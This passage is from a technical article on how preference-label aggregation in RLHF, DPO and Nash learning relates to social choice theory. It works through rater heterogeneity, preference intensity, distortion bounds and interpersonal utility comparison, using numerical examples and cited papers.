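The ranking can also change with the amount of noise in the raters' choices. In another of their examples, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. With ordinary Bradley–Terry noise and equal sampling, DPO ranks the first response above the second. If the raters' values stay the same but their choices are noisier, so that every gap in value counts half as much in the formula, DPO ranks the second above the first.

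Shirali and colleagues looked for such differences in opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated one set of utilities for each of three groups: Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third answer won the Borda count, though it was each group's second or third preference. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers inferred the utilities from how often each group chose each answer. That method treats disagreement among Republicans as noise around a single Republican opinion, which repeats, on a smaller scale, the assumption they criticize.

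### Several raters, or several labels from one rater

If labels stay anonymous, asking more people about the same pair only measures the split more precisely. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share who prefer one response among $m$ randomly drawn raters as $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the population's share. In the summary example, a developer would need roughly 100,000 labels to tell 49.7% from 50% with reasonable confidence, and those labels would show that more people prefer the wrong summary.

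If 70% of the population's labels favor A, that could mean that seven in ten people always prefer A, or that everyone picks A 70% of the time. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous binary labels identify the overall direction of preference, but developers cannot use them to distinguish between cases like these, however many labels they collect.

Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps separate these cases. Suppose a random rater from the summary example judges the pair twice, independently. Both labels favour the long summary 35% of the time, compared with 25% if all raters were alike. The size of this excess indicates how much the raters differ.

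Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. They replace the usual predicted share with

$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where $h$ is the fitted gap, $V$ is the estimated variance of the gap across raters, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has $\alpha = 0$, and the theory suggests $\alpha = 1$. Nobody has to answer the same question twice. The researchers train a second model to predict how one person labels any two pairs, and then ask it for the case where the two pairs are the same.

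In a simulation with three groups of raters, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise with lower average utility than the best responses. The corrected version favoured the best responses at $\alpha = 1$, and did so more clearly at higher values. However, the correction is an approximation that works best when gaps don't vary much. If we apply it with $\alpha = 1$ to the long and medium summaries alone, the solution closest to zero is a gap of −0.02, which still has the wrong sign.

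More labels from the same rater can recover the average itself. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study a developer who asks each sampled user to compare the same two models $d$ times on the same task. The obvious method, averaging estimates of each user's gap, is biased if the developer limits those estimates to the range that true gaps can take. When a user's true gap is at the top of that range, chance can push her estimate down but not up.

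One of their remedies uses harmonic numbers, $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, with $H_0 = 0$. If a user picks the first model $W$ times out of $d$, the estimate of her gap is $H_W - H_{d-W}$, divided by a constant for the noise level. This works because the log-odds can be written as an infinite sum,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and the expected value of the estimate is exactly the first $d$ terms. Applied to the three raters with gaps of +3, −1 and −1, the formula gives these expected averages:

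| Labels per rater on the same pair | Expected estimate of the average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.006 |
| 2 | −0.010 |
| 3 | +0.004 |
| 5 | +0.050 |
| 10 | +0.157 |
| Unlimited | +0.333 |

The sign becomes correct at three labels, but even with ten the expected estimate is less than half the true average.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility the developer wants to detect. Halving $\Delta$ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas with the obvious method it quadruples the minimum. Another of their algorithms randomizes the number of repeats and needs only a constant number on average.

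These results assume that repeated answers are independent, that the noise level is the same for everyone, and that the developer knows it. But a person who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it. Existing data also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of AI responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and each user's votes may all have been on different pairs.

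Halpern and colleagues describe results that need less repetition but assume that raters' utilities depend on a known set of features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can then reveal how many raters of each type there are. Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses can provide similar information. One comparison per rater cannot distinguish a group in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

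### Labels from every kind of rater

Suppose the developer knows which types of rater exist and gets a label from each type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then learn the policy that maximizes average utility, provided it ignores every pair on which the types disagree.

The three raters show why this works. All three choose the long summary with probability 0.953 × 0.269 × 0.269, or 6.9%, and all three choose the medium one with probability 2.5%. The ratio is 2.72, or $e^1$, where 1 is the sum of the raters' utility gaps (3 − 1 − 1). When independent raters agree, their odds multiply, so their utility gaps add. The developer has to divide the sum by three to get the average gap.

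In this example the method discards more than 90% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. The method also depends completely on raters' errors. If the three raters always chose the summary they preferred, they would never agree, and there would be nothing to train on.

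The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on an existing dataset of chatbot responses with simulated labels. The three types of simulated rater preferred long, medium and short text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and raised DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation followed the assumed choice model exactly, and the researchers redrew the three labels on each pair until they matched, which would require real raters to answer the same question many times.

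They also describe a more practical option, which is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses all the labels, but the developer must train and store several models.

Averaging works even though choices never reveal the absolute level of anyone's utilities, because adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities raises every response's total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), for example, sets each rater's average score to zero without affecting the combined ranking. Multiplying utilities lacks this property. If two raters value X at 1 and 5 and Y at 2 and 3, the product favours Y, by 6 to 5. If we add 10 to both of the first rater's values, the product favours X, by 55 to 36. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only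 weighted sums give a ranking that doesn't depend on these arbitrary levels.

### Anonymous labels and individual weights

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the difference that identities make in another way. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. They then prove that a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a simple procedure that answers each question by picking a random rater and copying her choice. In the summary example, this procedure would produce the long summary 49.7% of the time. The labels affect welfare only through the share on each side. As raters become perfectly consistent, each counts as one vote, however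 strongly she feels.

If the developer knows who gave each label, they can weight the labels differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that with suitable weights, which may vary from question to question, standard training can recover any weighted average of the individuals' preferences. If the labels are anonymous and equally weighted, at most one model reproduces the share of labels favouring each answer, and the developer can't move that model towards the average by changing how often each question appears.

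For the long and medium summaries, the true average utility gap of 0.33 corresponds to choosing the long summary 58.3% of the time. The developer can reach that figure by giving the first rater's labels 46% of the weight and each of the others' 27%, though calculating those weights requires knowing all three raters' utility gaps. Weighted binary labels can therefore express the right answer, but the developer must still estimate each rater's preferences to find it.

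Using consistency as a sign of intensity also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under noisy pooled training, a rater always gains by labelling as if her preferences were stronger than they are. If the second and third raters chose the medium summary every time instead of 73% of the time, the long summary's share would fall from 49.7% to 31.8%. When all raters are already perfectly consistent, they can't exaggerate this way because they can't become more consistent.

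### Does inconsistency mean weak preference?

All of these recovery methods assume that a rater who wavers cares less, but a rater may also waver because the comparison is hard. A rater comparing two long proofs may care a great deal which one is correct but be able to tell only 60% of the time. The formula gives her a gap of 0.4. If she compares two emails that differ only by a typo, she may pick the clean one 99% of the time and hardly care, yet the formula gives her a gap of 4.6. Response times have a similar weakness because, as *ResponseRank* notes, they also depend on the rater's speed and the complexity of the task.

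Carelessness can reverse a result. Suppose the first of the three raters clicks at random a fifth of the time. She now picks the long summary 86% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.8 instead of 3. The estimated average gap falls from +0.33 to −0.06, so the medium summary appears better. Collecting repeated labels from her or knowing which labels are hers would not correct this, because a careful rater with a mild preference can pick the long summary as often as a careless rater with a strong one.

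The link between stronger grades and agreement in HelpSteer3 only weakly supports the assumption, because easy comparisons may increase both.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent answers have several causes. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. Other raters may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. The classic evidence is a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Raters may also respond to features that a reward model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent but still measure something other than what the developer intended.

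In two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency shifted ratings in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts are evidence against the idea that inconsistency is only random noise around weak preferences. However, the removed raters may have had real preferences that differed from the others'. The evidence is also indirect for binary labels, because these raters used a scale.

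The same ambiguity affects estimates of intensity from real choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate preference model to each participant in four datasets. People differed in which options they favoured in the datasets on moral dilemmas and chatbot responses, but mostly in how strong their preferences were in the datasets on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. The researchers inferred that strength from the consistency of each person's choices, so some of these people may have differed in how carefully they answered rather than in how much they cared.

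## How much worse can the chosen response be when intensity is unknown?

If binary labels can't show which response has the highest total utility, a developer will sometimes choose the wrong one. The loss depends on how far the chosen response falls short of the best. In the savings example, C was the best response, with a total utility of 48. Borda chose B, with 31, so the best response had 1.55 times the utility of the chosen one. Plurality chose A, with 20, for a ratio of 2.4.

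A developer who has only the rankings can't calculate these ratios, because they depend on the utilities. Theorists can still work out the largest ratio that a rule could produce for any group. They call it the rule's distortion, a measure that Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. For a rule $f$ that selects the option $f$,

$$\text{distortion}(f) = \sup \frac{\max_x \sum_i u_i(x)}{\sum_i u_i(f)}$$

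where the supremum (the least upper limit) runs over all groups. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. With a distortion of 3, the best option may be three times as good as the chosen one, but never more than that.

How much worse the chosen response can be depends heavily on which utilities we allow. Suppose each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Three raters rank four responses AXBC, BXCA and CXAB. X gets 6 Borda points and the others get 4 each. X is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if every rater values only her first choice, X has zero utility for all three. Borda and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner therefore have infinite distortion under these assumptions.

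Plurality does better here. With $m$ options, its winner is the first choice of at least $1/m$ of people, each of whom values it at $1/m$ or more. The best option can therefore be at most $m^2$ times as good, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a bound of lower order than $m^2$. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) criticize the framework for recommending plurality, a rule that social choice theorists widely disregard.

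### When preferences come from distances

Another approach treats people and options as points in a space. Each person prefers closer options, and her distance from the chosen option measures how bad it is for her. The aim is now to minimize total distance, so distortion is the total distance to the chosen option divided by the smallest total distance to any available option.

Suppose A and B are 2 units apart. Of 100 voters, 50 are at B and 50 are midway between the two:

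| Voters | Total cost of A | Total cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at B | 100 | 0 |
| 50 midway | 50 | 50 |
| All 100 | 150 | 50 |

If the midway voters are slightly closer to A, the vote splits 50 to 50. A rule that breaks the tie in favour of A then selects an option whose total distance from the voters is about three times that of B.

Breaking ties in favour of B doesn't help, because the other 50 voters could be at A instead, with B's supporters midway between the two. The ballots would be identical, so a deterministic rule must choose the same winner in both cases, and in one of them that winner's total distance from the voters is three times the minimum. Tossing a coin would give an expected total distance of 100, only twice the minimum. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, set randomized rules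 aside, partly because people resist elections decided by chance. That objection is weaker for a language model, which samples its responses anyway.

With two options, majority rule picks one whose total distance from the raters is at most 3 times that of the other. Let $D$ be the distance between A and B, and suppose A wins. Only B's supporters are farther from A than from B, each by at most $D$. Each of A's supporters is at least $D/2$ from B, and A has at least as many supporters as B. The extra distance from choosing A is therefore at most twice the total distance to B.

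For more than two options, it took longer to find a rule that reaches 3. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the best known guarantee fell from 5, for the Copeland rule, to 4.236 and then to 3.

The distance assumption is restrictive. Gölz and colleagues point out that under it, if one person likes two options and another person likes one of them, the second person must like the other too. The savings example breaks this rule, because the raters who like tables are content with both A and C, while the screen-reader users love C but can't use A. A guarantee of 3 therefore doesn't cover that group.

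### One extra bit per voter

Abramowitz and colleagues ask how much a little information about intensity would improve the guarantee. They measure the strength of a preference as a ratio of distances, so a voter who is three times as far from B as from A prefers A with strength 3. Each voter reports which option she prefers and whether the strength of that preference exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The rule then gives each strong vote a weight of $(\tau+1)/(\tau-1)$ and each weak vote a weight of 1.

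In the tied example, the 50 voters at B feel strongly and the 50 midway voters don't. With $\tau = 1+\sqrt2$ (about 2.41), a strong vote's weight is also $1+\sqrt2$, so B wins by about 121 to 50.

In general, the distortion of this rule for two options is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tau+2}{\tau},\; \frac{3\tau-1}{\tau+1}\right\}$$

The two terms are equal, at about 1.83, when $\tau = 1+\sqrt2$. No threshold gives a lower value, and no deterministic rule can do better with the same information.

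Each term comes from a tie that the extra bit can't break. Put A at position 0 and B at position 1. In the first case, half of the voters are at B and the other half are at 0.29, just close enough to A for their preference to count as strong. Both groups report strong preferences, yet the voters' total distance from A is 1.83 times their total distance from B. A higher threshold would reduce this loss, because A's supporters would have to be closer to A to count as strong. In the second case, half of the voters are midway between A and B, and half are at 1.71, beyond B. Everyone reports a weak preference, and the ratio is again 1.83. A lower threshold would reduce the loss in this case, because the second group's preference would count as strong.

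Knowing who feels strongly can be more useful than knowing everyone's preference. With two options and a threshold of 2, a rule that receives only the strong voters' preferences has a distortion of 2, compared with 3 for a rule that receives every voter's preference without its strength.

Even exact strengths don't guarantee the best choice. Suppose A is at 0 and B is at 1, and half of the voters prefer A and half prefer B, all with strength 2.41. If A's supporters are at 0.29 and B's are at 1.71, the voters' total distance to A is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times their total distance to B. In the mirror image, the reports are the same, but the total distance to B is 1.41 times the total distance to A. The ratios show how each voter compares the options, but not how far she is from both. The best possible guarantee from relative strengths is therefore 1.41, and one bit per voter achieves about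 three quarters of the improvement from 3 to 1.41.

| What the rule receives | Best guarantee, two options | Best known guarantee, three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 3 | 3 |
| Direction and one bit for each pair | 1.83 | 3, without using the bit |
| Exact relative strengths | 1.41 | 2 |

For three or more options, Abramowitz and colleagues proved a guarantee of 3.35 with the extra bit. This was better than the 4.236 then available from rankings alone, but rankings alone now give a guarantee of 3. Their case for the extra bit is therefore strongest for a single pair of options, which is also what a rater usually sees.

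### Ballots that mark strong preferences

The paper by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, from January 2026, studies a ballot that asks for less. Each voter ranks all the options and marks the places in the ranking where she strongly prefers one option to the next. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, defines "strongly": her distance to the preferred option is at most $\alpha$ times her distance to the next. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore demands a stronger preference. For $m$ options, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below

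$$1 + 2\max\left(\alpha,\; \frac{1-\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}{1+\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}\right)$$

where $\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ is half of $m$, rounded down. With two options, the exponent is 1. At $\alpha = \sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, both terms in the brackets are 0.41, and the bound is about 1.83. This is the earlier result in a different notation, since $\alpha$ is $1/\tau$.

The bound rises quickly as options are added, reaching 2.95 with ten options and the same $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$, about 0.70, lowers it only to 2.41. Each mark covers only two neighbouring options in the ranking, so a series of weak preferences can add up to a large difference. At $\alpha = 0.41$, the distances of two options separated by five weak steps could differ by a factor of up to 82.

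A rule's distortion can still be below 3 if voters' strong preferences appear near the top of their rankings. Abbaszadeh and colleagues give a rule whose distortion is at most 2.33, for any number of options, if $\alpha$ is one third and every voter has a strong preference between her first and second choices or between her second and third. They expect most real voters to have strong preferences near the top, but they offer no ballots as evidence.

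These improvements also require voters to mark every preference that passes the threshold. If marking is optional, the best possible guarantee returns to 3, because voters might all leave the marks out. If marking is mandatory but the developer ignores the marks, the paper's lower bound on the resulting loss approaches a factor of 3 as the number of options grows. Many developers collect graded labels but train on binary ones, and this bound gives them a reason to check what the grades would have changed, although it describes a worst case and assumes that preferences can be modeled as distances.

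### Guarantees for RLHF, DPO and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues drop the distances and allow raters to make mistakes. Each rater assigns every response $x$ a utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1, and these utilities may differ completely between raters. A rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where the reliability parameter $\beta$ is the same for everyone. The developer has unlimited labels but may have only one from each rater. Distortion compares the highest average utility a language model could achieve with the average utility it achieves after training.

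They first prove that when each rater gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many responses. The cause is the bend in the logistic curve. Suppose raters would pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, which makes $\beta$ about 4.6. A minority of 2.3% values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Members of the minority pick the special response 99% of the time, while the others vote against it only 51.1% of the time. The two effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits the labels evenly. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the developer can find it only by guessing.

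Nash learning, which looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats in head-to-head comparisons, matches this limit exactly. Its guarantee holds for any way of sampling pairs and any limit on how far the language model may drift from its starting point. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee, even with no limit on drift:

| Chance of picking a worthless response over a perfect one | $\beta$ | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
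|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The upper bound on RLHF's distortion is the square of the figure for Nash learning. The true value may be lower, but Gölz and colleagues show that it always exceeds Nash learning's when there are at least three responses, and that it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their model.

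The difference arises because RLHF's Borda scores measure each response against the whole pool. In the proof, the logistic curve can therefore distort two comparisons, one between the chosen response and the pool and one between the pool and the best response. Nash learning compares its strategy directly with every permitted alternative, including the best one, so the distortion enters only once.

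The table also shows that, oddly, all the guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because fewer errors mean less information about intensity.

A limit on drift can make RLHF far worse. The following numbers, again with $\beta$ at 4.6, fit the construction that Gölz and colleagues use:

| Share of raters | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
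| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 99.5% of the responses in the comparison pool are $c$. The scores of $a$ and $b$ then depend almost entirely on how often each beats $c$. Response $b$ beats $c$ 4.9% of the time, because of the minority, and $a$ beats it 4.6% of the time, so $b$ gets the higher score. But the starting model hardly ever produces $c$, and the limit on drift keeps it rare, so the choice is effectively between $a$ and $b$. RLHF favours $b$, although its average utility is 0.04 compared with 0.21 for $a$, and $a$ would win 70% of direct comparisons between the two. Nash learning uses those direct comparisons and favours $a$.

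The loss here is a factor of about 5. In the same construction with $\beta$ at 10, the factor can exceed 600, and in general it grows exponentially with $\beta$. The loss depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the model is likely to give. Many developers sample the responses for comparison from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly in that case.

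RLHF's distortion has no limit if the developer chooses pairs in a correlated way, so that some pairings are much more common than expected from the popularity of the two responses. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, which also fits a single Bradley–Terry model and shows users new and highly ranked language models more often.

With several labels from each rater, a method could in principle beat the lower limit by looking for patterns within one person's answers. But the limit still applies to every rule under which a response that loses all its head-to-head votes gets no more than an equal share of the probability. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules, so collecting more labels per rater helps only if the developer also combines them differently.

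### When prompts conflict instead of raters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, find a similar loss even when all raters agree. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in initial training, and assume that later training changes only which strategy it uses for each prompt. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, it must often use one strategy for many of them. Choosing that strategy is like holding an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

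In their simplest example, the model has to answer three prompts with one strategy. The utilities below are one set that fits it:

| Prompt | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is nearly the best strategy for every prompt, though never the best. Borda selects A, and so would RLHF, because the labels don't show how narrowly C loses to A on two prompts or how badly A fails on the third.

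Zhao and colleagues think careful reasoning often resembles C. A model that backtracks to check its work wastes time on easy problems but catches errors on hard ones. For each of 50 questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as a rater. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports the idea that comparisons can penalize a cautious strategy, but it doesn't measure the resulting loss, because both answers were correct and the rater was a language model.

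Their general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training method that relies on comparisons. Even with unlimited, error-free labels, for some set of utilities the trained model falls short of the best possible one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. The theorem requires far more prompts than the model has strategies or ways of telling prompts apart.

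This seems to conflict with Gölz and colleagues, whose limits don't grow with the number of responses, but the two papers make different assumptions about errors. Gölz and colleagues assume that the chance of an error reveals the size of the utility gap, at least for one rater. Zhao and colleagues first assume no errors, then assume that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $u(x)/(u(x)+u(y))$. That probability is two thirds whether the utilities are 0.8 and 0.4 on one prompt or 0.002 and 0.001 on another. The labels therefore can't show that the first prompt matters 400 times as much, and the lower limit rises to the order of $m$. The more hopeful results depend on a particular formula for human error, which developers can't easily verify.

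Zhao and colleagues consider a small amount of numerical feedback the most promising remedy. They cite a voting rule by Amanatidis and coauthors that keeps distortion below a constant by asking each voter for on the order of $\log^2 m$ ratings.

### Are these worst cases realistic?

These results all describe the least favourable group, and such groups may be rare. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) therefore defines average distortion as the expected welfare of the best option divided by the expected welfare of the chosen one, when everyone's value for every option is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average distortion is at most 2, even for a rule that picks an option at random.

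With other distributions, though, the average can be almost as bad as the worst case. Suppose nearly all values are 0, and on average only one person in the group values a single option at 1. Everyone still has to submit a ranking, so the one ranking that reflects a real preference can't be distinguished from the arbitrary ones. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that every voting rule then has an average distortion of at least the order of $m$, and that picking an option at random is nearly as good as any rule. When values can only be 0 or 1, asking each person for one value is enough to keep average distortion below a constant. But their model assumes that people's tastes are unrelated, much like the random voters that made disagreement between voting rules look common, so it is no closer to real groups than the worst case is.

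A small test with human ratings found much smaller losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They then used ratings they had held back to measure welfare and calculate distortion separately for several groups. In the worst group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can choose different coffees for different groups, reduced this to 1.08. They also prove that distortion approaches 1 within a group whose members nearly all share a favourite, provided the limit on drift allows the model to choose it. However, the test had only four options, far fewer than the possible responses of a language model, and a formula generated the comparisons instead of people.

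The ratio depends on where each person's zero lies, which is a weakness. If we add 10 to every utility in the savings example, C's total becomes 138 and B's becomes 121. The ratio falls from 1.55 to 1.14, although C is still ahead by 17 and nobody's preferences have changed. Restricting utilities to between 0 and 1 gives the ratio a fixed meaning, but only by assuming where each person's zero is and that one person's units match another's.

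Total welfare is also open to dispute as a goal. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat it as one possible target, alongside limiting the harm to any participant and preventing raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse group. Defenders of majority rule might deny that it is even necessary, and would count choosing B over C in the savings example as a success instead of a loss of more than a third.

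## Can strengths reported by different raters be added together?

Adding up raters' utilities treats one rater's unit as equal to another's. In the savings example, C won by 48 to 31 because the three screen-reader users valued it so far above B. Suppose we stretch or shrink each rater's scale so that her favourite response gets 1 and her least favourite gets 0:

| Number of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
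| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Now B wins, as it did in the comparison with Borda when every rater had a span of two points. Nobody's preferences have changed, not even their preferences between gambles. If we multiplied all of one rater's utilities by ten, they would still describe the same choices, so we can't tell from the raters' choices alone how one rater's gaps compare with another's, or which scale is right.

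### Sceptics and defenders of comparison

In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic argument for doubting that feelings can be compared between people. One mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, he wrote, but if all its feelings were larger in the same proportion, nobody could discover the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects Arrow's rejection of such comparisons to economists after Jevons, including Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins. It adds that most social choice theorists have since moved beyond the early, negative interpretations of Arrow's theorem. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) says the most promising way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result is to use richer information about welfare that can be compared between people.

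John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gives the best-known defence of adding utilities. Harsanyi conceded that Pareto's followers had discredited the old idea of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable feelings. His theorem starts from weaker premises. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles, and the group's, obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

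Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and multiplying a rater's utilities by ten has the same effect as giving her ten times the weight. In the savings example, B scores higher than C if each screen-reader user gets less than 0.37 times the weight of anyone else. A sceptic can accept the theorem and still deny that any set of weights is the correct one.

Harsanyi also had an argument for equal weights. An impartial observer who was equally likely to be any of the nine raters would choose the response with the highest average utility. But to calculate that average, she must already be able to compare life as a screen-reader user with life as someone who likes tables. Another objection is that a utility derived from choices between gambles may not measure well-being at all.

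In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a natural unit from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If these increments count equally for everyone, we can compare raters' preferences by counting how many increments separate two responses for each rater. This answers Jevons only if people with finer perception deserve more weight, and a developer would still have to count the increments.

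Rough comparisons may be enough, however. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most of the options. In the savings example, C has the highest total as long as a screen-reader user's unit is worth more than 0.37 of another rater's unit. Many people who reject precise comparisons would accept that assumption.

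Majority voting avoids the problem in one sense, because counting votes doesn't require comparing anyone's utilities. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) defends a broad version of the old claim that social choice needs such comparisons, while accepting that the claim is false if read narrowly. A developer needs them to claim that majority voting gives the group the most benefit, but not to use it because it is a fair procedure.

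### Giving every rater the same range

The rule in the table above, which adds utilities after giving everyone a range from 0 to 1, is called relative utilitarianism. Range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins, is a practical relative of it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the rule by starting from strengthened versions of Arrow's conditions:

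- The group's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group.
- Swapping preferences between people changes nothing.
- The ranking of the available options (the menu) doesn't depend on preferences about options outside the menu.
- Removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest.

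No rule meets all five. Peitler and Schlag keep the first three and relax one of the last two so that it applies only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable if, for each person, it is exactly as good as some gamble between the others, so it lies within the range that each person's utilities already cover.

The proof derives the 0-to-1 scale by considering a menu on which each option is one person's favourite and the joint least favourite of everyone else. Treating people alike means the group must be indifferent between these options. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and only equal weights on 0-to-1 utilities make all the options on this menu equally good. Because adding or removing comparable options changes nothing, the same weights apply to other menus. The proof needs at least $2n+4$ possible options for $n$ people, so nine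 raters would need 22, which a language model can easily supply.

Relaxing the last condition gives a rule that sets each person's 0 and 1 by the worst and best available options. Relaxing the fourth gives a rule that sets them by the worst and best of all possible options, available or not. Peitler and Schlag illustrate the difference with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under option $x$ and 1,000 each under option $y$. The fifth has a fatal illness that only $y$ cures. If the scale covers only $x$ and $y$, each child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so $x$ wins by four to one. If the scale also has to cover outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and $y$ wins.

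The antidepressant example works the same way. If only A and B set the scale, A wins by seven to three. Now suppose the scale also covers response C, which tells the user to stop today. The seven raters who prefer A value C at 2, and we can assume the other three value it at 0. B then wins by 8.8 to 7.3, even if nobody considers showing C to the user.

The menu version is less affected by rewordings than Borda is. Adding two slightly clumsier versions of C to the savings example leaves the totals of A, B and C unchanged, as long as no rater finds them worse than her original last choice. But adding one terrible response can change the winner. If the developer adds a response that all nine raters value at 0, C is no longer at the bottom of the range for the raters who like tables. Their utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and C wins with 6.4, against 5.5 for B and 4 for A.

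Peitler and Schlag conclude that no single rule suits every situation, and they warn that a planner who can choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. They recommend the menu version for bargaining, where options that nobody would accept shouldn't matter, and the version based on all possible options for public policy. The second version is hard to apply to a language model, because raters would have to say how much they value the best and worst responses the model could give.

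### How raters can exaggerate

So far the raters have reported their utilities honestly. Suppose the developer asks for scores from 0 to 10 and adds them up. If the four raters who like tables report 10 for A and 0 for both B and C, A wins with 40, against 36 for C and 15 for B. Each of the four is 2 points better off than with C, but the group's true total utility falls from 48 to 20.

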